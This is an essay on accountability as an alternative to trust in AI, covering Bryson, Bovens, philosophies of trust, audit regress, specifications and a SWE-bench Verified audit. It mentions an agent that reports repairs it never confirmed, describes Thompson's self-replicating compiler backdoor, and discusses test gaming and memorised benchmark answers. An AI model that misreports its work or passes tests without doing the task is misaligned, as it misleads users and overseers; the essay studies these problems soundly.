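# Engineering AI Systems for Accountability: Specification, Measurement, Verification and Audit Trails as Alternatives to Trust

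## The claim that AI should be engineered for accountability

Engineering an artificial intelligence (AI) system for accountability means that the people who build and operate it state what it is for, measure how reliably it does that, record what it did, and answer for the harm when it fails. Supporters offer this approach as a replacement for trust. They argue that a hospital does not need to believe in a system's good character if it can check what the system does and knows whom to blame for its errors.

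Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, put the case in a short essay for the United Nations University. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because people can know "how likely it is to perform the task assigned, and only that task", and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage. She did not number the steps of her argument, but it needs six:

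1. Trust is the wrong relation to have with software. Bryson takes trust to be a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do, and she denies that software can be a person's peer.
2. Somebody can state the task.
3. People can know how likely the system is to perform it.
4. People can know that the system does only that task.
5. Records can show who did what, and why.
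6. Courts, regulators and others can make the humans behind the system answer for it.

Bryson defends some of these claims and takes others for granted. Most of the essay concerns records and human answerability. She assumes that somebody can state the task. Both claims about performance depend on this assumption, because without a stated task nobody can tell success from failure.

It is also much harder to show that a system does *only* its task than to show that it usually does its task. Suppose an AI system books the right flight in 990 of 1,000 trials. The trials give a decent estimate of how often it will book correctly, but they are weak evidence that it will never email a traveller's passport number to a stranger, because the testers checked only the bookings and not what else a program with access to email might do.

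The claims about records and answerability are easier to defend, because a court can blame a company for a system even if nobody measured its error rate. Bryson would count the missing measurement against the company.

### What accountability consists of

Politicians and companies use "accountability" as praise, often with no particular arrangement in mind. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a narrower definition whose conditions an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

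The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. One history, which Bovens repeats, starts in 1085, when William I required England's property holders to report a count of what they owned. Citizens now call the authorities to account, rather than the reverse, but a forum still gets much of its information from records.

Bovens wrote about European public institutions. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, carried his definition over to AI and gave more attention to the standard, meaning the rule or benchmark that the forum applies to the actor's conduct. They illustrate the relationship with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. Simplified to five parts, it looks like this:

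| Part | What it is | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whoever must explain | The bank that uses the AI system |
| Forum | Whoever can question and judge | The customer |
| Standard | What the forum judges the conduct against | The data behind a credit decision must not discriminate |
| Account | The explanation and the records behind it | The bank's explanation of how it assessed the customer's creditworthiness |
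| Consequences | What may follow from the judgement | A revised decision |

Novelli and colleagues call the accountable party the "agent". Bovens's word, "actor", is clearer here because "agent" in computing means a kind of AI system.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction separates being called to account from volunteering information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to impose formal sanctions.

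On this definition, a company that publishes a frank report about its model's failures is transparent but not yet accountable. It becomes accountable when a particular forum can question the report and act on the answers. Bryson made the same distinction in a conference talk summarised in InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026). She treated transparency as the means by which outsiders see whether a company followed good practice, and accountability as the end. According to Novelli and colleagues, a developer that answers only to itself is not accountable.

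Forums also run into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it can catch, or each individual in proportion to their part. Bovens finds the last of these the fairest, but it requires the forum to work out who contributed what, which is the original problem. Bryson prefers to hold the organisation to account. She told InfoQ that some people put too much responsibility on individual programmers, and that liability ultimately lies with the company that developed the software.

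### Learned components and agents

A programmer at the bank could write a rule to refuse a loan if repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, and anyone who reads the rule can object to it. A learned component's behaviour instead comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the component's outputs fit a body of data. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and nobody can tell what it is by reading the numbers. Most AI products combine learned components with ordinary code, so some parts of a system may be easy to inspect and others very hard.

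Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot write the rule themselves. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of identifying objects in images, where decades of attempts to define the rule by hand made slow progress, but extracting patterns from large sets of labelled pictures has worked. He warns that when engineers leave the details of a rule to the system, the rule does not get even the basic scrutiny that they and policymakers would give to one they had drafted themselves.

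An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (Bryson, 2026) credits Pattie Maes with an early argument for using the word "agent" for both animals and "animats", or artificial animals, so that researchers could discuss natural and artificial intelligence together. The word now covers commercial products, and Bryson describes experienced builders of agents watching in horror as ordinary users give passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated.

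According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), AI agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and nobody can simply take back a wrong output. A loan officer can disregard a credit score, but an agent that misreads a file at its third step may delete it at the fourth, before anyone has checked its work.

### The objection that nobody can understand these systems

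Bryson acknowledged in 2018 that many people think accountability is impossible for AI systems because they are complex, they learn, or they act with some autonomy. Peters (2022) explains in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that a model may have millions of interacting parameters, so even experts struggle to say how it reached an output. When such a model rejects a job applicant, it may have combined work experience, grades, age and gender in a way that no one can disentangle.

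Developers sometimes attach a second model to explain the first. One such method, LIME, changes features of the input a little at a time, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. For a medical case, it might return "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The explanation is easy to read, but the original system never used the simple model, so the explanation can misidentify what drove the decision.

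Bryson replies that society already manages without this kind of understanding, and points to banks and governments, which people have held accountable for centuries. Their staff also learn and have autonomy, and their brains are far more obscure than anything engineers build on purpose. We still assign credit and blame, with the help of accounts and logs. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter for lawyers, Bryson (2020) adds that no company audit has ever examined employees' synapses. Auditors look for audit trails, or perhaps witnesses, that indicate whether people followed appropriate procedures.

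In the same chapter, she denies that a system that learns is outside human control. People choose the algorithm and the training data, decide when the system is good enough to release, and pick the tests for deciding that. Each of these choices is easy to document. Automation may leave fewer people who can testify, but it allows more thorough records than anyone could bear to keep on paper. Testers can also learn a good deal about a system without looking inside it, by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. Where chance plays a part, they can use statistics to estimate the probability of each outcome. Courts already handle this kind of evidence about medical outcomes.

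Psychological research gives her some support. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems, and raises the concern that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Peters describes an experiment in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then by sleight of hand gave them the other photograph and asked them to justify the choice. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

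If the objection is that nobody may assign blame without a full causal explanation, Bryson's reply seems decisive to me, because no bank would meet that standard either.

The reply also shifts attention from the system's output to the company's conduct. An auditor can establish whether the firm that built the hiring model tested it for age bias, but may still be unable to tell a rejected applicant whether she was turned down because of her age. When Bryson writes that records can show who did what and why, the "why" refers to the reasons of the people who built and released the system.

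### Inscrutability as a choice

Joshua Kroll goes further than Bryson and denies that any computer system is wholly inscrutable. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that whoever decided to deploy a system must have had reasons to think it adequate for some purpose, and that outsiders can examine those reasons even when they cannot follow the mechanism. If there were no good reasons, Kroll calls the deployment malpractice.

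Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing each computation. One is to study its design: what its makers required of it, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The other is to measure its inputs, its outputs and their effects on people. His example of measurement is COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll uses the score's design to explain this gap. He says it follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

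Kroll treats failures to reproduce a system's behaviour the same way. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can make a past run exactly repeatable even when the system uses randomness. If a run can't be repeated, it is because they decided not to build the system that way.

This argument is persuasive about secrecy, missing documents and careless testing, but less so about the learned component itself. When nobody can write the rules for a task, such as recognising objects in images, the alternative to an opaque component may be a much worse system or no system at all. Using the component is still a choice, but better engineering would not remove its opacity. According to InfoQ, Bryson advises that in such cases the law should favour the simplest kind of AI that does the job.

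Kroll also concedes that good audit data will not produce accountability by itself, because the authorities who hold it may fail to act on it. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou similarly argue that the main difficulty is a shortage of political will to assign accountability, since they consider the technical and legal problems of control fairly well understood.

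### Where the comparison with institutions is weak

Banks and governments are imperfect models of accountability. Bovens wrote his article because critics saw serious gaps in the accountability of the European Union. Engineering projects have gaps too, with or without AI. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, causing about $370 million in direct losses, because a number in its software was too large for its assigned format. Kroll recounts that investigators traced the failure in detail, but even with that record, nobody held any individual or part of the development team directly responsible. Kroll does not regard this as a plain failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency was clearly responsible and engineering practice changed afterwards.

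The members of an institution can also answer questions, and their answers can shape their later decisions. Peters argues that when people give reasons for a decision, they often commit themselves to acting in line with those reasons. A manager who tells a tribunal that she rejects candidates only for lack of experience gives her colleagues a standard to hold her to, and she will tend to follow it. A program that generates explanations for a hiring model makes no such commitment, and its explanation of one rejection does not constrain the model's next decision.

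Peters claims only that this makes human decisions more transparent in some cases, and he compares one person with one system. Bryson could answer that the company gives the reasons and can regulate itself. If the company tells a regulator that its model ignores age, it can test the model and retrain it until that is true. But somebody has to do that work, whereas the manager commits herself by answering.

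Punishment raises a deeper difficulty. Penalties deter people who dread losing status, liberty and property, and Bryson holds that no one can program that dread into a machine. This is why she wants the penalties to fall on humans and rejects legal personhood for AI. In a bank, however, the threat of punishment also influences the employee making the decision. A clerk tempted to approve a friend's bad loan thinks about being sacked. Bovens counts this among the effects of accountability, because actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust their behaviour before it comes.

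If a learned component replaces the clerk, there is nobody at the desk to deter. The threat reaches only the executives and engineers, who have to work out, before release or through close monitoring afterwards, what the system will do in cases they have not seen. Testing and restrictions must then control the system's behaviour, as fear of dismissal controls a clerk's in a bank. Accountability therefore depends mostly on the claims for which Bryson's essay offers the least argument, namely that people can state the task, know how likely the system is to perform it, and know that it will do nothing else.

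## Can an AI system be trusted at all?

Bryson's first claim, that trust is the wrong relation to have with software, depends on what trust means. She reserved the word for peers. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used it more broadly in its 2019 ethics guidelines, calling for trustworthiness in every actor and process in an AI system's life cycle, including the technology itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that the group was wrong about what people can trust.

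Ryan sorts philosophers' definitions of trust into three accounts. In all three, when A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. The accounts differ over why A expects B to act.

| Account | Why A expects B to act | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A predicts it, and B's motive does not matter | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
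| Affective | B has goodwill towards A and is moved by A's dependence | AI does not qualify, because it feels nothing towards A |
| Normative | B has a commitment to A and ought to honour it | AI does not qualify, because it cannot bear responsibility |

A radiologist can meet the rational account's conditions for trusting tumour-detection software by checking how many tumours it has found so far. Ryan accepts this, but denies that such a prediction amounts to trust. He borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so the rational account implies that they trust him, but they do not if they know his motive. Trust can also exceed what the record supports, as when enemies who have broken their word before sign a peace treaty.

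On the affective account, a trusted friend keeps a secret because she cares about the person who told her, not to avoid trouble. Ryan argues that programmers can make a system imitate such care, but that nothing matters to a system that cannot consciously feel. On the normative account, a trustworthy person understands what others expect of her, can refuse for a good reason, and can fairly be blamed if she fails. Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy in this sense would let manufacturers avoid responsibility for a crash by blaming the car's own decision.

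The affective argument is the less secure of the two. Ryan considers only narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks), and anyone who thinks a future system might have feelings will not accept his conclusion as permanent. Karen Jones, whose account of trust he uses, allowed for artificial agents, writing in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). The normative argument can rely on Bryson's point that penalties do not deter a program, so people must take the blame.

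Defenders of the rational account could say that Ryan has only renamed what they call trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry notes that theories of this type do not try to separate trust from reliance, and critics fault them for it. But the distinction matters to engineers because trust and reliance differ in what people may reasonably do after a failure.

### A failed brake and a broken promise

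In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from only relying on their habits, and most later writers start from that distinction. People who trust, she writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on his habits.

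Suppose a driver takes her car to a garage because the brakes feel soft, and the mechanic promises to replace a worn hose. If he replaces it, but the new hose has a flaw nobody could have seen and the brakes fail on a hill, she may be terrified and furious, but it would make no sense to demand an explanation from the hose. If he forgets and returns the car unrepaired, he has let her down, and she can ask him why. If he knew the worn hose was dangerous and billed her for a new one without fitting it, he has betrayed her.

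Philosophers disagree about whether every breach of trust, including the forgetful mechanic's, is a betrayal. Many think it is. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that they have misread Baier, and that betrayal requires a commitment to be loyal. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, whereas one who finishes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal betrays him. Baier herself later took a harder line on promises, counting a broken one as a betrayal of trust that the promiser had encouraged (Baier 1994, *The possibility of sustaining trust*). For AI, however, the important distinction is between being disappointed and being let down.

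A conversational AI agent blurs that boundary because it can produce the words of a promise. If the driver's agent arranges the repair and tells her that the garage has replaced the hose, when the garage has done nothing, she will probably feel let down. That does not mean the agent owed her anything, but she can reasonably demand an explanation from the company that sold her a program that reports repairs without confirming them.

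Ryan discusses a similar case, invented by the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur will not run a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani imagines feeling let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

### Trusting a rope

C. Thi Nguyen thinks this whole tradition has overlooked a kind of trust. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes it as relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts her rope in this sense thinks about the next hold instead of the rope. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground as much as someone walking on firm ground, but lacks this kind of trust because she tests the ground at each step.

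Nguyen offers this as a second kind of trust, beside the kind people have in one another. It explains why climbers say a rope betrayed them, as people say their memory or shaking hands betrayed them. The climbers had made the rope part of how they act, so when it failed, a part of them failed. Nguyen also answers the suggestion that such trust is really trust in the manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since she bought it, and she can't learn that from the maker's good intentions. Tallant likewise holds, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, that people really do trust inanimate objects.

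This seems right as a description of how people treat software. Nguyen and his wife share a shopping list on their phones, and in the shop he buys whatever is on it. Nobody could get through a day while questioning every calendar alert and search result. But Nguyen also warns of a kind of gullibility, in which people let a device direct their attention and choices before considering whether it should. When each part of a system uses what the last one supplies without checking it, the system works quickly, but errors spread easily.

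If Nguyen is right, Bryson's claim that nobody should need to trust AI can mean that somebody examines the system before users stop thinking about it, as a climber inspects her rope before leaving the ground, and that somebody keeps examining it afterwards. The claim cannot mean that every user must always stay suspicious.

### Why "trustworthy AI" may be the wrong goal

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that encouraging people to trust AI is either irresponsible or incoherent, depending on what trust means. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as in Nguyen's account, encouraging it is irresponsible, because systems that sort people into categories can reinforce prejudice and someone needs to watch them. If trust instead requires good motives, or a willingness to trust in return, encouraging it is incoherent, because present systems have neither.

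Supporters of "trustworthy AI" might answer that they only mean AI whose outputs people have good reason to believe, and that error rates measure how good that reason is. Rathkopf and Heinrichs test this answer with a case in which an oncologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI system in 990. Judged by error rates alone, the AI's answer is better supported.

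They reply that the kind of error matters as well as the number. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who labels pictures almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would doubt that Roger knew what a cube was. Image classifiers make mistakes like this. After researchers made a slight, deliberate change to a photograph of a panda, one classifier labelled it a gibbon and gave that label a 99% probability. People know roughly what mistakes doctors make because they make similar ones themselves, but they have no such knowledge about a neural network.

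It can still be reasonable to rely on the AI system despite this reply, because its ten errors are better than the oncologist's fifty unless they are much more harmful. If each of its errors did six times as much harm as one of hers, its ten would do as much damage as sixty of hers, and she would be the safer choice. An error rate is therefore incomplete evidence, even for someone who wants only to rely on the system and not to trust it.

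### Trusting the inspectors

In *AI and Trust* (2023), security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes two relations that people call trust. Interpersonal trust concerns a person's intentions, while social trust concerns the reliability and predictability of strangers, which laws and security technologies enforce. Someone sending a parcel across town can rely on interpersonal trust by asking a friend to carry it, or on social trust by paying the post office to deliver it. Both may work, but only the post office's method can serve a whole country.

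Schneier expects people to mistake AI services for friends because the services are conversational, even though companies run them for their own benefit. He wants governments to regulate these companies and hold them accountable for what their systems do.

He also says that at a restaurant he trusts the health codes the cooks work under, not the cooks themselves. Much of this is reliance in Baier's sense. Baier describes customers who have lost trust in their fellow shoppers after someone poisoned food on the shelves, but who still rely on the guards to frighten poisoners off. But a diner does more than predict that health inspectors will inspect. She thinks they owe it to the public, and she would feel let down, at the very least, if she learned that they took bribes. Social trust therefore combines reliance on the cooks with trust in the officials who watch them.

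Knowles and Richards, in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), apply this thought to AI. They argue that the public needs institutions with the power to set rules and punish those who break them more than it needs knowledge of individual systems. This is more realistic than asking each citizen to read test reports. But it depends heavily on the quality of the institutions, which invites an objection to the whole programme.

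### The regress objection

The objection is that accountability moves trust and never removes it. Its premises are these:

1. Someone who does not trust a system needs evidence of how it behaves before she can sensibly rely on it.
2. She cannot produce most of this evidence herself, so other people and their tools must produce it.
3. She is then vulnerable to those people's mistakes and dishonesty, and to faults in their tools.
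4. She can ask a second party to check the first, but this makes her vulnerable to the second party.
5. The chain of checkers has to stop somewhere.

At the end of the chain, she depends on someone nobody has checked. Relying on the last checker's fear of punishment, as a critic of the objection might suggest, would not remove the need for trust, because someone has to do the punishing. Baier makes this point about forced labour, where coercion replaces cooperation but people must still trust "the overseer with his whip to do his bit".

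Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known technical example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and every new compiler built with the old one would still contain them. An inspector who read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler would find nothing, because she would be relying on a compiler whose machine code she had not inspected.

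In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life from the 1980s. He argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. An AI company could pass such an audit by showing minutes and signatures from its risk committee, while the auditors learn little about what its model does. The public then trusts the auditors, whose work is difficult for outsiders to judge.

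Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that targets and inspections can damage the trust they are meant to restore. She said professionals end up working to meet indicators that reward whatever is easy to measure, and answer to regulators and managers more than to patients or pupils. She compared such scrutiny to pulling up plants to check their roots. She still wanted accountability, but a more intelligent kind, based on informed and independent judgement, that left institutions some room to govern themselves.

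O'Neill's complaint applies to only part of the case for accountable AI, because repeated testing can't demoralise a tumour detector. It does apply to the radiologists who use the detector and the engineers who build it. If a hospital makes them fill in forms all day, they may become less conscientious and so less likely to report a fault.

### Why it matters where trust goes

The regress objection is sound as far as it goes, but it does not show that moving trust is pointless. Baier analyses trust as a relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and accountability can reduce what C includes. A patient who relies on a company's own claims about its tumour detector trusts the company to choose suitable scans, count the errors and publish the bad results. If an outside laboratory tests the detector on 1,000 scans that the company has never seen, she no longer has to trust the company's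 count, though she does have to trust the laboratory to choose suitable scans and count honestly. That requires less trust than relying on the company's good faith in everything it does.

Accountability can also spread trust across parties who have no reason to protect one another. If two rival laboratories each miss a dangerous defect 10% of the time, and they fail independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if they use the same scans and the same method, the second may miss whatever the first missed, which would leave the figure at 10%. A second check therefore helps only if it differs from the first.

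David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a method called diverse double-compiling to detect Thompson's trick. An inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick and the process is repeatable, the final product should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can have flaws or even malicious code of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. This requirement is much weaker than Thompson's conclusion that people can trust only code they wrote themselves.

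Finally, trust that has moved away from a system's builder can still be corrected. If the laboratory keeps its scans and results, a sceptic can repeat the count years later, which nobody can do with a company's assurance that its engineers are careful. None of these advantages exists when one company builds the system, tests it, keeps the records and chooses an auditor who depends on its fees, because people are then back to trusting that company.

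Even a good arrangement will depend on some trust. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses comes before any justified belief. If so, the regress affects every way of finding things out and is not a particular flaw in a regulator's methods.

It also doesn't refute Bryson's claim that nobody should need to trust AI, because that claim doesn't rule out needing to trust people. Ryan quotes her describing AI as a set of techniques "by which we should be increasing the trustworthiness of our institutions and ourselves". He also allows for trust in the companies behind a system and the individuals who work there.

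Giving up trust in the system itself makes more work for the people responsible for it, who have to work out the limits of its job and write them down. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because he took charge of more than the parents had left to him. Most babysitters need no rule against painting, since normal people pick up the cues that show where their job ends. An AI agent may follow many such cues too, but someone who merely relies on it cannot assume that it will follow the one that matters.

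## Specifying the task and its limits

A company that deploys an AI agent needs a specification, a statement of what the system must do, under which conditions, and what it must never do, precise enough for someone to check. The company cannot leave as much unsaid as the parents in Baier's example did. Bryson assumed that someone could write such a specification.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Developers can settle the definition and the conditions before they build the system, but they can gather the evidence only once it exists. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover bad conduct as well as bad results, so an agent that reaches the right answer by breaching someone's privacy has failed.

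### A specification for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. Its specification could have five parts:

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Operating domain (the conditions in which the specification holds) | Requests about orders less than 90 days old, where the refund due is 200 euros or less |
| Required result | Pay the buyer what the refund policy dated 1 September 2026 allows, or refuse if it allows nothing |
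| Tolerated error rate | At most 1 wrong refund in every 1,000 refunds paid |
| Forbidden actions | Never pay more than 200 euros, and never read card data |
| Conduct outside the domain | Pay nothing and refer the request to a person |

A wrong refund here means a payment to someone the policy does not entitle to it, or a payment of the wrong amount. If the agent pays 20,000 refunds a year, the shop is accepting about 20 wrong ones, which would cost it at most 4,000 euros. It accepts no such rate for card data, because a leak could harm customers far more than a mistaken payment harms the shop. (Finding out whether the agent really stays below 1 in 1,000 is a problem of measurement.)

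The policy needs a date because policies change. If the shop shortens its return period on 1 October, a refund that was correct on 30 September may be wrong a day later, and anyone who examines the payment later has to know which version applied. Among their examples of failure, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, include an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about whether his ticket qualified for a refund. A Canadian tribunal made the airline honour what the chatbot had told him. Stoica and colleagues suggest that companies specify the policy in a form that software can use to check each answer.

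Even this small specification is incomplete. The error rate counts only refunds paid, so an agent that referred every request to a person would be useless but have no recorded errors. It would breach the required result, but the shop has not specified how often it will tolerate such breaches. Counting every referral as a failure would also be wrong, because an agent that notices it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a human has worked reliably, according to Pan and colleagues. The shop would therefore need a further limit on needless referrals and wrongful refusals, and somebody would have to decide which referrals were needless.

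A system can also meet its specification and still do wrong. Kroll distinguishes between two meanings of correctness, whether a system follows its makers' rules and whether those rules are the right ones. European Union law makes sellers liable for faulty goods for at least two years. If the shop had told its agent to refuse all requests about orders over 90 days old, the agent could have obeyed and still denied customers a legal right. Referring those requests to a person avoids the problem if that person knows the law.

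### Operating domains on roads and in the air

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles call the operating domain an "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows SAE, an engineering society, in defining it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include the weather, place, time of day and kind of road or traffic. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. A slow shuttle's domain might instead be fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Standardland's *ODD* describes a vehicle limited to one area, daylight and speeds of up to 25 miles per hour.

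Safety guidance from the University of York requires the makers to show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by returning control to a human driver or by putting itself where the risk is lowest. If the makers cannot show enough safety within the domain, they may have to restrict it further. The idea is useful for accountability because engineers who cannot defend a broad claim can defend a narrower one, although the vehicle will be less useful.

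Some of these limits are easy to detect, such as a speed or a time of day. Others are vague, since a road can be dry except for a long puddle under a bridge. The refund agent's limits are easy to check, because the age of an order and the sum due are numbers in a database, but they don't catch every case that should go to a person. For example, a customer might write that her 40-euro kettle, bought a month ago, leaked and burned her hand. Her request falls inside the domain as the shop wrote it, though any sensible clerk would call a manager before refunding her. The shop's lawyers would probably add injuries to the list of cases that go to a person once they had seen one like this.

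Aviation has long worked with written limits. An airliner's flight manual states the weights, speeds and altitudes within which the crew may fly it, and autopilots disconnect when they lose the measurements they depend on. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows that handing control to a person is safe only if the person is ready to take it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. Handovers from the refund agent are less urgent, since a customer can wait until Monday, but an employee with 400 referrals to clear may approve them without reading them.

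The Ariane 5 rocket failed because its engineers reused software from Ariane 4 without rechecking the conditions under which it worked. The subroutine that crashed kept the rocket balanced on the ground. Kroll recounts that it had no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had left it running in case of a short delay to the launch. Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed much more slowly than Ariane 5, so it never produced a number too large for the software's format. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, and the subroutine crashed. The backup computer had already crashed because it was running the same computation.

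### When nobody can write the rule

Some tasks have exact specifications. A program has sorted a list of numbers correctly if no number in the output is larger than the one after it and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A few lines of code can check both conditions for any list, and engineers can write them as formulas and try to prove that a program always meets them. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order.

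Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a pedestrian. It would have to include a man pushing a bicycle, a child in a dragon costume and a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, but exclude a statue and the model on a bus-shelter poster. Engineers therefore use labelled pictures. They train the system on some of them in place of a rule, and test it on others because they have no general way to check its answers. If a street scene resembles none of these pictures, nothing the engineers have written determines the right answer, even though almost any driver would know it.

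Stoica and colleagues distinguish between describing what a task should achieve and describing how to verify the result. For a task such as "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0", one description does both, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For most tasks people give AI systems, the description of the goal is imprecise and doesn't provide a way to verify the result.

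Only part of the refund agent's task can be specified exactly. Ordinary code can calculate that a customer who returns two of three identical shirts should get two-thirds of her money back. But if the policy allows the return of "unworn" shoes, someone has to decide whether the scuff in a customer's photograph came from walking outside or around the bedroom. For such judgments, the shop will probably rely on examples, as the makers of a pedestrian detector do, and collect cases that experienced clerks have already decided.

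Testing against decided cases is reasonable and often the only option. The danger is that people start treating a pass as if the system had done the task.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Software should be well suited to this kind of testing, because a computer can run a program and compare its behavior with what was intended. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for two years to compare their models. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project whose programmers had already fixed the fault or added the feature. A model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the changed program passes the tests for the fix or feature and still passes the tests for everything else.

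OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, three engineers to a problem, and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable programmer.

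In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the task did not. One description called for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a model that solved the problem but gave its function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they checked for things that the description left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

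The 59.4% figure is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its own model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Choosing problems this way makes the audit likely to miss tests so lax that bad code passes them, because a model will tend to pass those tests and the problems will never reach the auditors.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench tests, even after the researchers adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The study was fairly small. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR also points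 out that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result does not rule out that they could have produced acceptable code. Still, the rejections show that the tests left out much of what maintainers require of a change.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. Passing such a problem is evidence of what the model remembers.

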